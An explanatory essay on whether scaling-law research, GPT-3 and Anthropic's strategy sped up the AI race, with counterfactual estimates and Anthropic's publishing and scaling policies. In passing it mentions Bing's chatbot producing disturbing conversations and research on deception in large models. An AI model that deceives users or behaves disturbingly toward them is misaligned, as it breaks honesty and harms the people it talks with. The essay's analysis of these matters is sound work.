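The paper's advice on size was useful in 2020, when developers did need to make their models bigger. At the compute of RoBERTa-Large, the 2022 results favour a model of about 6 billion parameters, so OpenAI's 2.7 billion was much closer than RoBERTa-Large's 355 million. The comparison is loose because RoBERTa had a somewhat different training task. The advice became harmful when developers kept following it at much larger compute budgets. One model from 2022 had 530 billion parameters but only 270 billion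 training tokens, about a fortieth of the tokens Hoffmann and colleagues would have recommended for a model of that size.

The paper's broader claim that more compute would reliably give better models was right, and probably mattered more than its advice on how to use that compute. Ho and colleagues found that added compute contributed more to the progress of language models between 2012 and 2023 than better methods did. An estimate of how much faster the race to build powerful AI has moved than it would have without the paper should therefore depend mainly on whether the paper persuaded people to spend more on compute, and only secondarily on that advice.

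### Scaling laws in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still improving the formulas. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the 2020 and 2022 versions. On one large collection of training runs, the combined formula cut the error in predicting larger models by about two thirds compared with the 2022 formula, but it barely improved the most distant predictions. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows how easily formulas fitted to a narrow set of experiments can mislead. When fitted only to runs with the same ratio of data to parameters, the 2020 formula explained about half of the variation in runs with other ratios, and the 2022 formula explained 78%.

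In late 2024, news reports that several companies were disappointed with their largest new models led some people to announce the end of scaling. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, took the reports as growing evidence that pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, was running short of good data. He warned that laws with compute thresholds, such as the European Union's AI Act, might become less effective. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, thought it was too early to say. AI has kept improving quickly since then, but more of the improvement now comes from outside pretraining.

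Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. They also let models do more computation before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, did better on a mathematics competition as either its training or its thinking time increased. Those gains also needed exponentially more compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such reasoning models improved performance about as much as using ten times the compute in the main stage of training, at a much higher cost per answer.

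The 2020 formulas have no term for reinforcement learning or thinking time, and a single multiplier is a poor substitute because the gains vary by task. Narayanan and colleagues report that o1 improved greatly on mathematics and physics exams but barely at all on English. They also found that when a model makes repeated attempts at a coding problem and an imperfect checker picks the answer, performance can peak after about ten attempts and then decline. A developer can still use a scaling law to plan the main stage of training, but it gives much less guidance about what the finished system can do.

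## The charge that the scaling work sped up the race, and the replies

Some people in AI safety think the scaling work sped up AI so much that no later safety research could make up for it. Remmelt Ellen, who has supported research teams at AI Safety Camp, a training programme, made this case in a September 2025 essay on the researchers who left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Ellen called them "moderate accelerationists" and openly presented only one side. Much of Ellen's evidence comes from *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI by the journalist Karen Hao.

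### The case against the scaling group

According to Hao, the scaling work grew out of a safety project. In 2017 one of Dario Amodei's teams at OpenAI was testing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. The team began by teaching a simulated figure to do backflips. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". OpenAI's first language model, GPT-1, was too limited, so he began working with Alec Radford, who had led its development, and their researchers built GPT-2.

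GPT-2 then helped OpenAI raise money. Microsoft was considering a large investment, but its co-founder Bill Gates had doubts. OpenAI's work on video games and robotic hands didn't impress him, and he wanted AI that could digest books and help with research. In April 2019 OpenAI researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2, which won him over just enough for the deal to go through. Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer and supplied a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's most powerful chips.

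At the time, researchers called a model large-scale if it trained on a few dozen chips. Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips at once for GPT-3. Many colleagues doubted this would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually, but OpenAI's other leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, backed him.

Ellen argues that this push gave OpenAI a huge model when no other company was willing to pay for one. Competitors could then learn how to get similar results from the scaling-laws paper and the GPT-3 paper. GPT-3's commercial release attracted more competitors, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI built on GPT-3's successors, set off the race to spend. Ellen doesn't think the scaling-laws paper contained dangerous secrets, but objects that it brought scaling to competitors' attention sooner, when people worried about safety should have wanted slower progress. "If you go ahead publishing anyway,"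 Ellen wrote, "you're acting as a capability researcher".

Ellen thinks the group could have tried to stop the scaling when they saw GPT-1, even if it meant losing their jobs. Ellen gives the example of Timnit Gebru, whom Google forced out in a dispute over a paper on whether language models were getting too big.

Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by "at least a few years", and says Amodei's group removed most of the obstacles. But the guess is about the whole company, where other people also wanted to scale. Ellen acknowledges that Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling of OpenAI's language models and that Radford, who led the work with Amodei, had made no public commitment to safety. OpenAI might still have built GPT-3 later if Amodei's group had refused to take part. Ellen thinks it might have run out of money first, which is plausible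 given how much the Microsoft deal depended on GPT-2.

### Would another company have done it?

According to Ellen, Amodei's team expected another company to scale up language models soon if they didn't. Some of the basic ideas certainly came from people with motives other than safety. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher, defended his own work on RLHF. A commenter on the essay pointed out that ordinary researchers working on language at Google invented the transformer, and that Radford's idea of training it to predict text had nothing to do with alignment.

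Building the models sooner can do harm even if someone else would have built them later. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* wrote that "Doing things sooner matters a lot", and that most work in science and engineering mainly makes things happen sooner. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, also rejects the excuse that others would soon do the same work. Conjecture thinks the harm is much greater than it may appear, and that an argument for advancing capabilities has to be more than plausible.

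How much sooner depends on what other companies were doing, and they were already building bigger language models before the scaling-laws paper came out in January 2020. Brown and colleagues list several in the introduction to the GPT-3 paper. The table below adds some later models. It leaves out "sparse" models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each word and so look bigger than they are.

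| Announced | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI (GPT-2) | 1.5 billion |
| August 2019 | Nvidia | 8 billion |
| October 2019 | Google | 11 billion |
| February 2020 | Microsoft | 17 billion |
| May 2020 | OpenAI (GPT-3) | 175 billion |
| April 2021 | Huawei | 200 billion |
| December 2021 | DeepMind (Gopher) | 280 billion |
| April 2022 | Google (PaLM) | 540 billion |
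| May 2022 | Meta (OPT-175B) | 175 billion |

The largest model grew about elevenfold in the year before Microsoft's. Microsoft announced its model less than three weeks after the scaling-laws paper appeared, so the paper can't have been the reason for building it. If growth had continued at the same rate without GPT-3, a model of GPT-3's size would have followed Microsoft's after

$$12 \times \frac{\ln(175/17)}{\ln(17/1.5)} \approx 11.5 \text{ months},$$

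which means early 2021, about eight months after GPT-3 came out.

The date projected from the trend is probably too early, because the projection assumes that companies would have kept raising their budgets just as fast. A model with ten times the parameters costs at least ten times as much to train on the same text, so at some point an executive has to approve a very large sum. GPT-2 had also encouraged other companies to build bigger models, so the trend used to measure OpenAI's influence already reflects some of that influence.

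Hao's reporting suggests that executives would have been slow to approve such sums. GPT-3 shocked researchers at Google, which had invented the transformer. Jeff Dean, who led Google's research division, urged colleagues to combine their computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders didn't adopt the idea until ChatGPT threatened the company's business. Researchers at Meta (then Facebook) asked for the resources to build large language models, but their leaders weren't interested, so the researchers put together what computing power they could. In China, GPT-3 increased interest in large models at Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu, but these companies took on the work without dropping other projects.

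A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that no team in China would have received even $1 billion for such an expensive technology without clearly explaining what it would be good for. Hao concluded that other companies and investors in Silicon Valley didn't commit unlimited money to scaling until after ChatGPT either.

DeepMind moved earlier. Geoffrey Irving, who had led research in OpenAI's safety group, joined DeepMind in October 2019 and soon circulated a memo he had brought with him that argued for scaling up language models. GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into them. Irving arrived three months before the scaling-laws paper came out, so OpenAI's ideas would have reached DeepMind even if OpenAI had never published them. This weakens the case against the paper but not against the group, since the memo also came from OpenAI.

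Volunteers formed EleutherAI in July 2020 to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, a study of how other developers caught up with GPT-3, finds that donated computing power was the most important help for groups with little money. It reports that EleutherAI first used chips that Google lent to researchers for free, but these weren't enough to train a model like GPT-3. CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company that wanted to test its new hardware, then provided free computing power for GPT-NeoX-20B. That model came out in February 2022, nearly two years after GPT-3, with about a ninth of the parameters.

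The inevitability defence is stronger for the technology than for the spending on it. Several companies knew how to train large transformers by 2020, but only OpenAI is known to have been planning anything like GPT-3 at the time. Even after seeing it work, the other companies were cautious about scaling. GPT-3 was over 100 times the size of GPT-2, but Google's PaLM, two years later, was only three times the size of GPT-3.

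### Being first, to leave time for safety

Amodei also argued that OpenAI should get ahead of its competitors. Hao writes that after GPT-2, when OpenAI was warning about the dangers of such models, Amodei told colleagues that the company should scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately. He argued that his team could use the lead to make the model safe, and that if OpenAI held back, a more careless developer might build such a model first and release it sooner.

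For this to work, OpenAI had to stay ahead and Amodei's group had to control how it used the lead. OpenAI made staying ahead harder by publishing its methods. During the roughly nine months that it held back the full version of GPT-2, Connor Leahy, a programmer outside the company, used its published description to train a model of the same size, though not necessarily as good. Training took about a week on Google's chips, according to his *Addendum*. Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI and Conjecture.

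GPT-3's cost made it harder to copy. Huawei announced a model of similar size 11 months later, and DeepMind published Gopher after 19 months, so OpenAI had a lead of around a year. But OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, two weeks after the paper, through an interface that let other companies' software send text to the model. Ellen says Amodei hadn't intended such a quick commercial release and felt that Altman had misled him. Amodei and his allies left within months, and OpenAI kept the model and what remained of its lead.

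Some OpenAI researchers at the time recommended slower scaling instead of getting ahead. Safety researchers would have had less powerful models to study, but competitors would also have had less to copy. Ellen thinks the lead produced only superficial safety improvements, mainly from using RLHF to make models behave acceptably. Customers and regulators would have demanded this of any company. Microsoft, for example, quickly restricted its Bing chatbot in 2023 after disturbing conversations with it caused an outcry.

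### Hardware overhang

Some people at OpenAI also feared a hardware overhang, a stock of unused computing power that would let AI jump ahead suddenly once someone used it. If developers waited, chips would keep getting cheaper and more plentiful, and the first company to build human-level AI might be able to run thousands of copies at once. If developers scaled up early, the best AI would always need a large share of the available hardware, and people would see its abilities grow in smaller steps.

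Ellen quotes Christiano as a defender of this argument. Christiano wrote that it had been a common motivation in OpenAI's early years and that "in hindsight this effect seems like it was real". He guessed that the effect was worth more than all the extra direct work safety researchers would have done if AI had progressed more slowly over the previous five years.

Christiano did not think this claim justified the speed-up. When a reader pointed out that he had called the argument wrong in his next paragraph, Christiano explained that he had compared only one benefit with one cost, and that other costs were larger, such as the safety field having less time to grow. He accepted that the overhang was real but thought that, overall, faster progress had done more harm than good.

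Altman made a broader version of the argument in February 2023. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought it safest for powerful AI to arrive soon but develop gradually, partly because "shorter timelines seem more amenable to coordination". A year later, reports that he was seeking huge investments in chip manufacturing made this position look inconsistent, since more chips would increase the overhang. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in a passage quoted under *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, wrote that "the entire justification for OpenAI's strategy is invalidated by this move." But Altman's conduct doesn't show that the argument was wrong in 2019, and he wasn't among those who left for Anthropic.

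The stronger objection is that using hardware leads companies to make more of it. When OpenAI needed more chips, Microsoft built more data centres and Nvidia increased production. Epoch AI estimates that compute has grown fivefold a year, which fits this objection. Early scaling did not leave developers short of hardware later. But the growth has been fairly steady, as people who feared a sudden jump had hoped.

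Most of the slack in 2020 was money that companies could have spent on compute but hadn't. If a dollar buys 40% more compute each year, a developer that waits three years and then spends the same amount gets only about 2.7 times the compute ($1.4^3 \approx 2.7$), while compute growing fivefold a year rises 125-fold in the same time. GPT-3 used up very little of the unspent money and gave companies a reason to spend the rest.

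*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls hardware overhang "a pretty bad argument" for racing ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares think racing would be suicidal because researchers are too far from solving alignment. If they are right, smoother progress toward dangerous AI helps little unless people heed the warning it gives them and stop.

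The overhang defence also conflicts with the claim that someone else would have scaled up anyway. If a competitor would have built GPT-3 within a few months, OpenAI had little overhang to prevent, because hardly any unused hardware would have accumulated by then. A five-year delay might have created a serious overhang, but then OpenAI's work brought large models forward by five years. A defender can use both arguments only if the delay would have been somewhere in between.

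### Replies from an investor and an employee

Ellen's essay also criticised Anthropic's funders. One of them was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing supporter of AI safety. He led Anthropic's $124 million first funding round, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He told Semafor in April 2023 that he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". He had also worried at the time that a new company would add to the competition and speed up development, saying "this is proliferation".

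By 2023 Tallinn thought the strategy had failed. He told Semafor that Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than the other laboratories he had seen, but he wasn't sure that anyone should be building such systems. He had arranged for someone he trusted, Luke Muehlhauser, to join Anthropic's board. Muehlhauser, who had helped develop the idea of differential progress, left in 2024.

In reply to Ellen, Tallinn wrote that Anthropic would "certainly" have raised the same amount without him, perhaps on better terms. He noted that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money and that venture capitalists had backed other companies started by people from OpenAI. He thought Anthropic's founders had wanted investors like him because they didn't want the profit motive to have much influence. He thought his involvement might have helped them recruit. A world in which he had declined to invest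 didn't seem obviously better to him.

If Tallinn's money was that easy to replace, it did little to speed up AI. But that also limits the good it did, because Anthropic would have existed in much the same form without it. His investment would then matter only through the profit, which he said he would spend on AI safety, and the signal his support sent. He conceded that if AI progressed very quickly, he might not be able to sell his shares in time for the money to help.

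Wei Dai, a long-time writer on AI risk, turned down an invitation to invest in the same round, mainly to avoid suggesting that starting another AI company was a good idea for safety. Tallinn said that this concern had made him hesitate too.

An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong and that Hao wasn't a reliable source on Anthropic. The employee also disagreed with Ellen about whether Anthropic had published important safety research and whether commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. Outsiders can't check the reply, because the employee didn't specify which facts were wrong and referred to relevant information that isn't public. The employee questioned Hao's reliability on Anthropic, but the evidence about the scaling work concerns OpenAI and its competitors before Anthropic existed.

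Another commenter thought Ellen cared too much about speed. The commenter argued that if everyone who worries about AI risk refuses to work on leading models, people who don't worry about it will do the work instead, and progress will slow only slightly. In terms of the inequality from the first section, the commenter thinks the harm $h$ of each month is small and the benefit $S$ of having careful people in charge is large. Ellen's account of 2020 gives a reason for caution about the second estimate, because Amodei's group trained GPT-3 but did not get to decide how OpenAI released it.

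### The paper, GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Ellen's charge combines four events that probably had very different effects: the scaling-laws paper in January 2020, the GPT-3 paper in May, the sale of access to GPT-3 from June, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

Publishing the scaling laws probably had the smallest effect. Hao's examples of competitors changing course all follow GPT-3 or ChatGPT rather than the paper alone. Outsiders who read the paper learned its main message at most four months before GPT-3 demonstrated it more convincingly. That head start probably mattered little unless a company did something important in the meantime.

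The research mattered more inside OpenAI, where it guided the design of GPT-3. It also affected the decision to start Anthropic. A person who left with Amodei told Hao that they were "on a clock" because the scaling laws implied that leading models would keep getting more expensive, so they had to leave soon if they wanted to compete. The research may therefore have brought a new competitor into the race earlier, even if publishing it had little effect.

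The models that followed also look more like copies of GPT-3 than applications of the 2020 formula. Gopher and its contemporaries used about as much text as GPT-3, although the formula called for more data as compute increased.

The GPT-3 paper's effect is harder to separate from that of the commercial interface, because OpenAI launched them two weeks apart. Researchers could learn the method from the paper, and the interface let outsiders try the model and build products with it. Hao says that access sparked new interest across the industry. But the larger sums of money came after ChatGPT. It had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release, and UBS analysts couldn't recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. Google's leaders declared a "code red", and in April 2023 they merged DeepMind with Google's other main AI group.

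Google could have built something like ChatGPT earlier. It published a paper on a chatbot called Meena in the same month as the scaling-laws paper, and it announced a much larger one, LaMDA, in May 2021. It didn't offer either to the general public as a product. Google was therefore delayed mostly by its leaders' unwillingness to release a chatbot, and OpenAI decided to release ChatGPT almost two years after Amodei's group had left.

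### How much sooner?

In early 2023, commenters on Christiano's essay tried to estimate how much ChatGPT had sped up AI. A critic of RLHF guessed that it had added the equivalent of $10 billion to investment in AI, out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion for the year. Another commenter thought that an increase of 2% to 5% might bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, by one or two weeks. Including other effects, this commenter estimated that the whole release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, arguing that more of the new money would go directly towards AGI and that Google and Microsoft might now race each other.

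These figures are compatible with Ellen's "few years" because they measure different things. Ellen was guessing how much earlier a product like ChatGPT appeared, while the others were guessing how much earlier AGI would arrive. Most of an early start on one product can disappear by the time AGI arrives.

There is no similar estimate for the scaling work. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the same critic thought the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had raised total investment more than ChatGPT did. On the critic's figures, GPT-3 would then have sped up the arrival of AGI by more than 8 to 16 weeks. The other participant, who defended the work on RLHF, agreed that the better argument for harm was that safety-motivated people had helped to train language models at all, but warned against crediting each event with the same investment. OpenAI's existence, Google's caution,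 the transformer and Microsoft's willingness to invest all affected how much companies spent, and GPT-3 needed several of them.

The known dates suggest that publishing the scaling laws sped up AI by at most four months, and that building GPT-3 when OpenAI did sped it up by roughly eight months or more. The speed-up from GPT-3 could have been two or three years, because Google's and Meta's leaders were reluctant to spend even after they had seen the model. How much of that speed-up is due to Amodei's group depends on whether Sutskever, Radford and Altman would have gone ahead without them. Estimates of how much the work sped up the arrival of AGI are only guesses, ranging from weeks to a few months.

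To narrow the range for GPT-3, a historian would need to know what Google and DeepMind had budgeted for language models in early 2020, before they saw the model. Neither company has published those budgets.

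## Anthropic's policy on publishing capability research

The researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic knew as much as anyone about making language models more capable. In 2023 the company said it would generally not share new knowledge of that kind. It also said it had to keep building leading models, which meant it would continue to produce such knowledge.

Anthropic had never hidden that it wanted stronger models. In its launch announcement of May 2021, it promised research towards "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems". Andy Matuschak collected this and other early statements by the company in *Anthropic AI*.

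### Why Anthropic wanted leading models

The fullest account of Anthropic's reasoning is its *Core views on AI safety*, published in March 2023, the month the company first released its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic argued that researchers can't do the most important safety work on small models alone. The worst problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how a method's effects change with size before they trust it on the next model. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it. Anthropic added that renting access to another company's model isn't enough, because researchers need the model itself to look inside it or retrain it.

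The need for large models varies with the kind of research. Anthropic's interpretability team discovered induction heads by studying small language models. The argument for using large models is more convincing for problems such as deception, which a small model may be too weak to show.

Anthropic acknowledged that under its plan, safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and wrote that it must make every effort to prevent this. But it thought too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far less advanced than the leading ones.

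### What it publishes and what it keeps

Anthropic sorted its research into three categories.

| Category | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Make AI better at any sort of task | More efficient language models, better reinforcement learning |
| Alignment capabilities | Train AI to be more helpful, honest and harmless | RLHF, Constitutional AI (training a model to follow written principles) |
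| Alignment science | Find out whether AI is really aligned and whether the training methods work | Interpretability, tests that try to provoke bad behaviour |

Anthropic said it generally didn't publish capability research because it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It did regularly publish safety research.

Under these definitions, the 2020 scaling-laws paper was capability research because it showed developers how to get a lower loss from the same compute. By then its lead authors worked at Anthropic, which probably wouldn't have published it. The policy still allowed scaling research with a safety purpose, such as measuring how a tendency to deceive changes as models grow.

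The categories classify research by what researchers are trying to do, so they can miss capabilities externalities, which depend on what other people can do with the results. Anthropic conceded that alignment methods are often economically valuable, but it still counted RLHF as real safety research because later safety methods built on it and because it makes models more useful as assistants in alignment work. Those reasons can hold even though RLHF also helped make chatbots profitable. A similar case on the science side is the work on induction heads, which Hungry Hungry Hippos drew on.

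In early 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said Anthropic had published all its interpretability work so that others could benefit. He said the work had no commercial value for about four years and was only starting to have some.

Keeping capability research private is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than it was for MIRI, because companies have ordinary business reasons for secrecy. Billy Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* (2024) that Anthropic's executives counted its "proprietary algorithms" among the things that would keep it independent and at the frontier. The policy is therefore weak evidence of the company's motives, though it may slow the spread of new methods.

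Keeping training methods secret doesn't stop Anthropic from using them. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the cost of a given level of AI ability was falling about fourfold a year, and that companies had responded by spending roughly ten times as much each year. If he is right, Anthropic will use its secret methods to build a stronger Claude, and competitors will then have a stronger product to match.

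### The model it held back in 2022

Anthropic also said it would be careful about showing what its best models could do, even if it didn't publish how they worked. It had already held back the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research instead of releasing. According to Perrigo, Amodei made that decision in the summer, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when, by its own account, the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

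Amodei has given the same main reason several times. In 2025 he said that Anthropic hadn't been sure that the model was safe or that the company wanted to "kick off a race". In a February 2026 podcast, quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, he said that "probably the world gained a few months" and that the choice had a clear business cost. Amodei has a stake in this account, and he gave it after everyone knew how ChatGPT had turned out. But the company had given a vaguer version of the reason in March 2023, so he didn't invent it years later.

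His estimate is plausible as an upper limit. If Claude would have set off the same rush as ChatGPT, holding it back delayed that rush by three months counting from the summer decision, or by seven or eight counting from the spring. But a start-up of 50 people might not have had the computing power to serve millions of users, in which case its chatbot would have attracted less attention. Any delay may have lasted, because it would also have postponed the investment that followed.

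Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right but called it "not totally clear-cut". He compared it to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each side does better by betraying the other, though both would be better off if they cooperated. Anthropic's restraint could delay a race only until another company released a similar product. The decision also won Anthropic a good deal of trust, because many people in AI safety took it as a sign that the company would put safety ahead of money.

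### Did Anthropic promise not to advance the frontier?

Some people believed that Anthropic had promised never to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. They were surprised in March 2024, when the company released Claude 3 and advertised it as better than competing models on most common benchmarks.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had understood from Amodei that the company was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern Branwen got a similar impression from talking to Amodei in October 2022: Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would sell access only to second-best ones and wait for someone else to raise the standard. Nishad Singh, a former executive of FTX, which had also invested early in Anthropic, reportedly thought so too.

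Amodei's public remarks were looser. In a March 2023 podcast, he said Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build models far bigger than other companies' models, and should do safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". These remarks don't clearly rule out being slightly ahead.

Anthropic staff remembered it differently. One researcher wrote that before joining they had never had the impression that the company would avoid advancing the state of the art. The strategy had seemed vaguer to them, something like thinking carefully about each release and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety research. Other employees told a critic that holding back may have been a priority for a while but was never an explicit commitment. When an outside observer asked Anthropic about this in 2024, the company reportedly said it had no policy against releasing models well beyond the state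 of the art and believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond it.

That answer is odd, because some people defended Claude 3 by saying it hadn't advanced the frontier at all. Anthropic's main comparison was with the original GPT-4, which was then a year old. A newer version of GPT-4 scored higher than Claude 3 on every test for which both had results. Users still found Claude 3 better at some practical work, especially coding.

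In a pitch to investors that leaked in April 2023, however, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Branwen argued that this didn't contradict the promise, since a company can train the strongest model and sell a weaker one. Another commenter found it hard to believe that anyone would invest billions of dollars in a company that had sworn never to sell a better product than its main competitor.

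Nobody has produced a written commitment. Most likely, Anthropic's leaders intended in 2022 to let others release stronger models first, said so privately to several people, and later changed their minds without announcing it. Claude 1 and Claude 2 fit that intention, since neither was as strong as GPT-4. People who gave the company money, ideas or years of work because of what they had heard have a fair complaint, even if Anthropic broke no formal promise.

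### The rules in 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the development and release of stronger models to the safety measures the company had ready. Restraint now depended on how dangerous Anthropic's own models were, not on how good its competitors' models were, as it would have under the understanding that Moskovitz and Branwen described. The new policy therefore allowed Anthropic to lead the field as long as its safeguards kept up.

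*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical piece in the newsletter Tech Trenches, argues that only one line in that policy really bound the company, a commitment to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to a news report carried by The Greek Courier (2026), it replaced hard commitments with "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals and said it would grade its own progress. The same month, Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei as saying the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder.

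In July 2026, Anthropic's website still carried its 2023 statement that it generally didn't publish capability research. The statement gives no criteria for exceptions, and outsiders can't tell how much research Anthropic withholds. Under the policy as written, Anthropic generally keeps better training methods private but can publish research on interpretability and on how alignment changes with scale.

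Anthropic no longer avoids leading in AI capabilities. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale. Such a release speeds up AI more if competitors hurry their own models in response, and outsiders can rarely tell whether they do.

### Who should work at the frontier?

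Anthropic justifies this by arguing that someone will build powerful AI anyway. In its written guidance for Claude, which the forum commenter kouteiheika quoted, the company calls its position "a calculated bet" that it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier "than to cede that ground" to others. The commenter who told Ellen that speed mattered less than who does the work made the same argument about individuals, and expected that progress would slow only slightly if they refused to take part.

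The size of that slowdown depends on how easily a company can replace the people who refuse. Suppose a researcher's work would bring powerful AI forward by $m$ months, and a replacement would do a share $r$ of it. Suppose also that competitors, seeing the result, speed up by a further $c$ months. Then the researcher's counterfactual speed-up is

$$\Delta t = (1 - r)\,m + c$$

If $m$ is one month, $r$ is 0.9 and competitors don't react, refusing the job delays powerful AI by about three days. A worried researcher could easily do enough good inside the company to outweigh that. If the researcher has rare skills, as the people who scaled GPT-3 may have had, $r$ is much lower and the delay is longer.

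For someone joining an existing company, $c$ may be close to zero. Founding a company is different because it adds a competitor that hires its own engineers, raises its own money and puts new pressure on the others. Some of Anthropic's critics told Perrigo that its models increase dangerous competitive pressure, whatever the value of its safety research. Its defenders reply that the money invested in Anthropic would otherwise have gone to start-ups that care less about safety, or to Google's own projects. That may be true of some of the money, but there is little sign that Anthropic's existence made it harder for OpenAI to raise funds.

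Amodei held Claude back because he feared that one release would set other companies racing, which assumes that $c$ can be large. He responds to this concern by saying that the race had started by the time Anthropic released anything. That argument works for a model that trails the leaders, like the first Claude, but it is weaker for one that sets a record, unless competitors are already going as fast as they can.

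The benefits of being at the frontier are also uncertain. Amodei describes a "race to the top", pointing out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy within months. This is the best evidence that a careful company can change its competitors' behaviour, but competitors can also follow it towards weaker rules, as Anthropic might have led them to do in February 2026. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned in 2024 that such voluntary policies "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

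In *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, Matuschak had made a related objection to the 2023 document. He wrote that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all face strong incentives to accelerate, and that the company hadn't explained why it would resist them or discussed how its actions would affect other developers. This objection also applies to Anthropic's plan for the worst case. If alignment proves nearly impossible, the company would use its evidence to persuade governments to halt development. Governments might well believe a leading developer that said this, but the developer would be asking them to shut down its main source of income.

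Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, made a more modest case for joining. He thought working there might be the best way for him to help, partly because he could help design Claude's character, but he wasn't confident that it was. His reasons apply less to an engineer whose job is to make training cheaper.

A company can compete while asking for a slowdown. One critic of Claude 3 wanted Anthropic to keep competing but also to call on governments to enforce a worldwide pause, which would let the company stop without falling behind. Anthropic had written in 2023 that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries but had to prepare for the outcomes it expected rather than the ones it hoped for.

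## The argument that safety researchers' contributions are too small to matter

Most safety-motivated researchers have far less influence than Anthropic's founders. Many work at small nonprofits or universities and never train a leading model. When critics ask whether their papers speed up AI, these researchers often answer that the industry is so large that one more paper hardly changes its pace.

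The argument has two premises. Companies put far more people and computing power into training methods than safety groups do, and several teams usually close in on a result at about the same time, as Chen's and Wang's teams did with induction heads in January 2026. If both are true, a single safety paper barely changes when powerful AI arrives.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano wrote that he expected safety research to cause only a small part of all progress in capabilities, because few people do it, they aren't trying to speed AI up, and each extra researcher adds less when many already work on the same thing. He added that the details of a particular case could overturn this expectation, but that most critics hadn't looked at them.

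### How small is the safety field?

Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis*, counted about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety, about 600 of them in technical research. If each of the 1,100 cost $300,000 a year, the field would cost $330 million a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, about 15 times as much. Some of the 600 technical researchers work at AI companies, so the safety field and the companies overlap.

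A participant in an online debate about capabilities externalities guessed that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. The participant thought that even 10% more people working directly on capabilities might add only 3%, because their work would overlap with other people's and they would have to share computing power.

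A 1% speed-up lasting a year brings AI forward by less than four days, which is less than nine minutes for each of 600 technical researchers. The true average is probably lower, because 600 people are much less than a tenth of all AI researchers.

These figures depend on the guess of 1%, which nobody has measured. A large workforce also doesn't guarantee that someone has already had a given idea. In *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, Cameron D. (2026) discusses a similar argument, that safety researchers can talk freely about capabilities because specialists have thought about them more deeply. Cameron D. used to make this argument but now rejects it, partly because some problems can be approached in so many ways. A company with a thousand engineers has surely tried the obvious step sizes for training, but may not have tried an odd idea from another field.

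### What a 10% gain is worth

Suppose a safety paper contains a method that gives developers 10% more effective compute, and that effective compute is growing tenfold a year. The method is then worth as many days as the industry would need to grow by 10% without it:

$$365 \times \frac{\ln 1.1}{\ln 10} \approx 15 \text{ days}$$

(A method that cuts the compute needed by 10% is worth slightly more, about 17 days, because $1/0.9$ is 1.11.)

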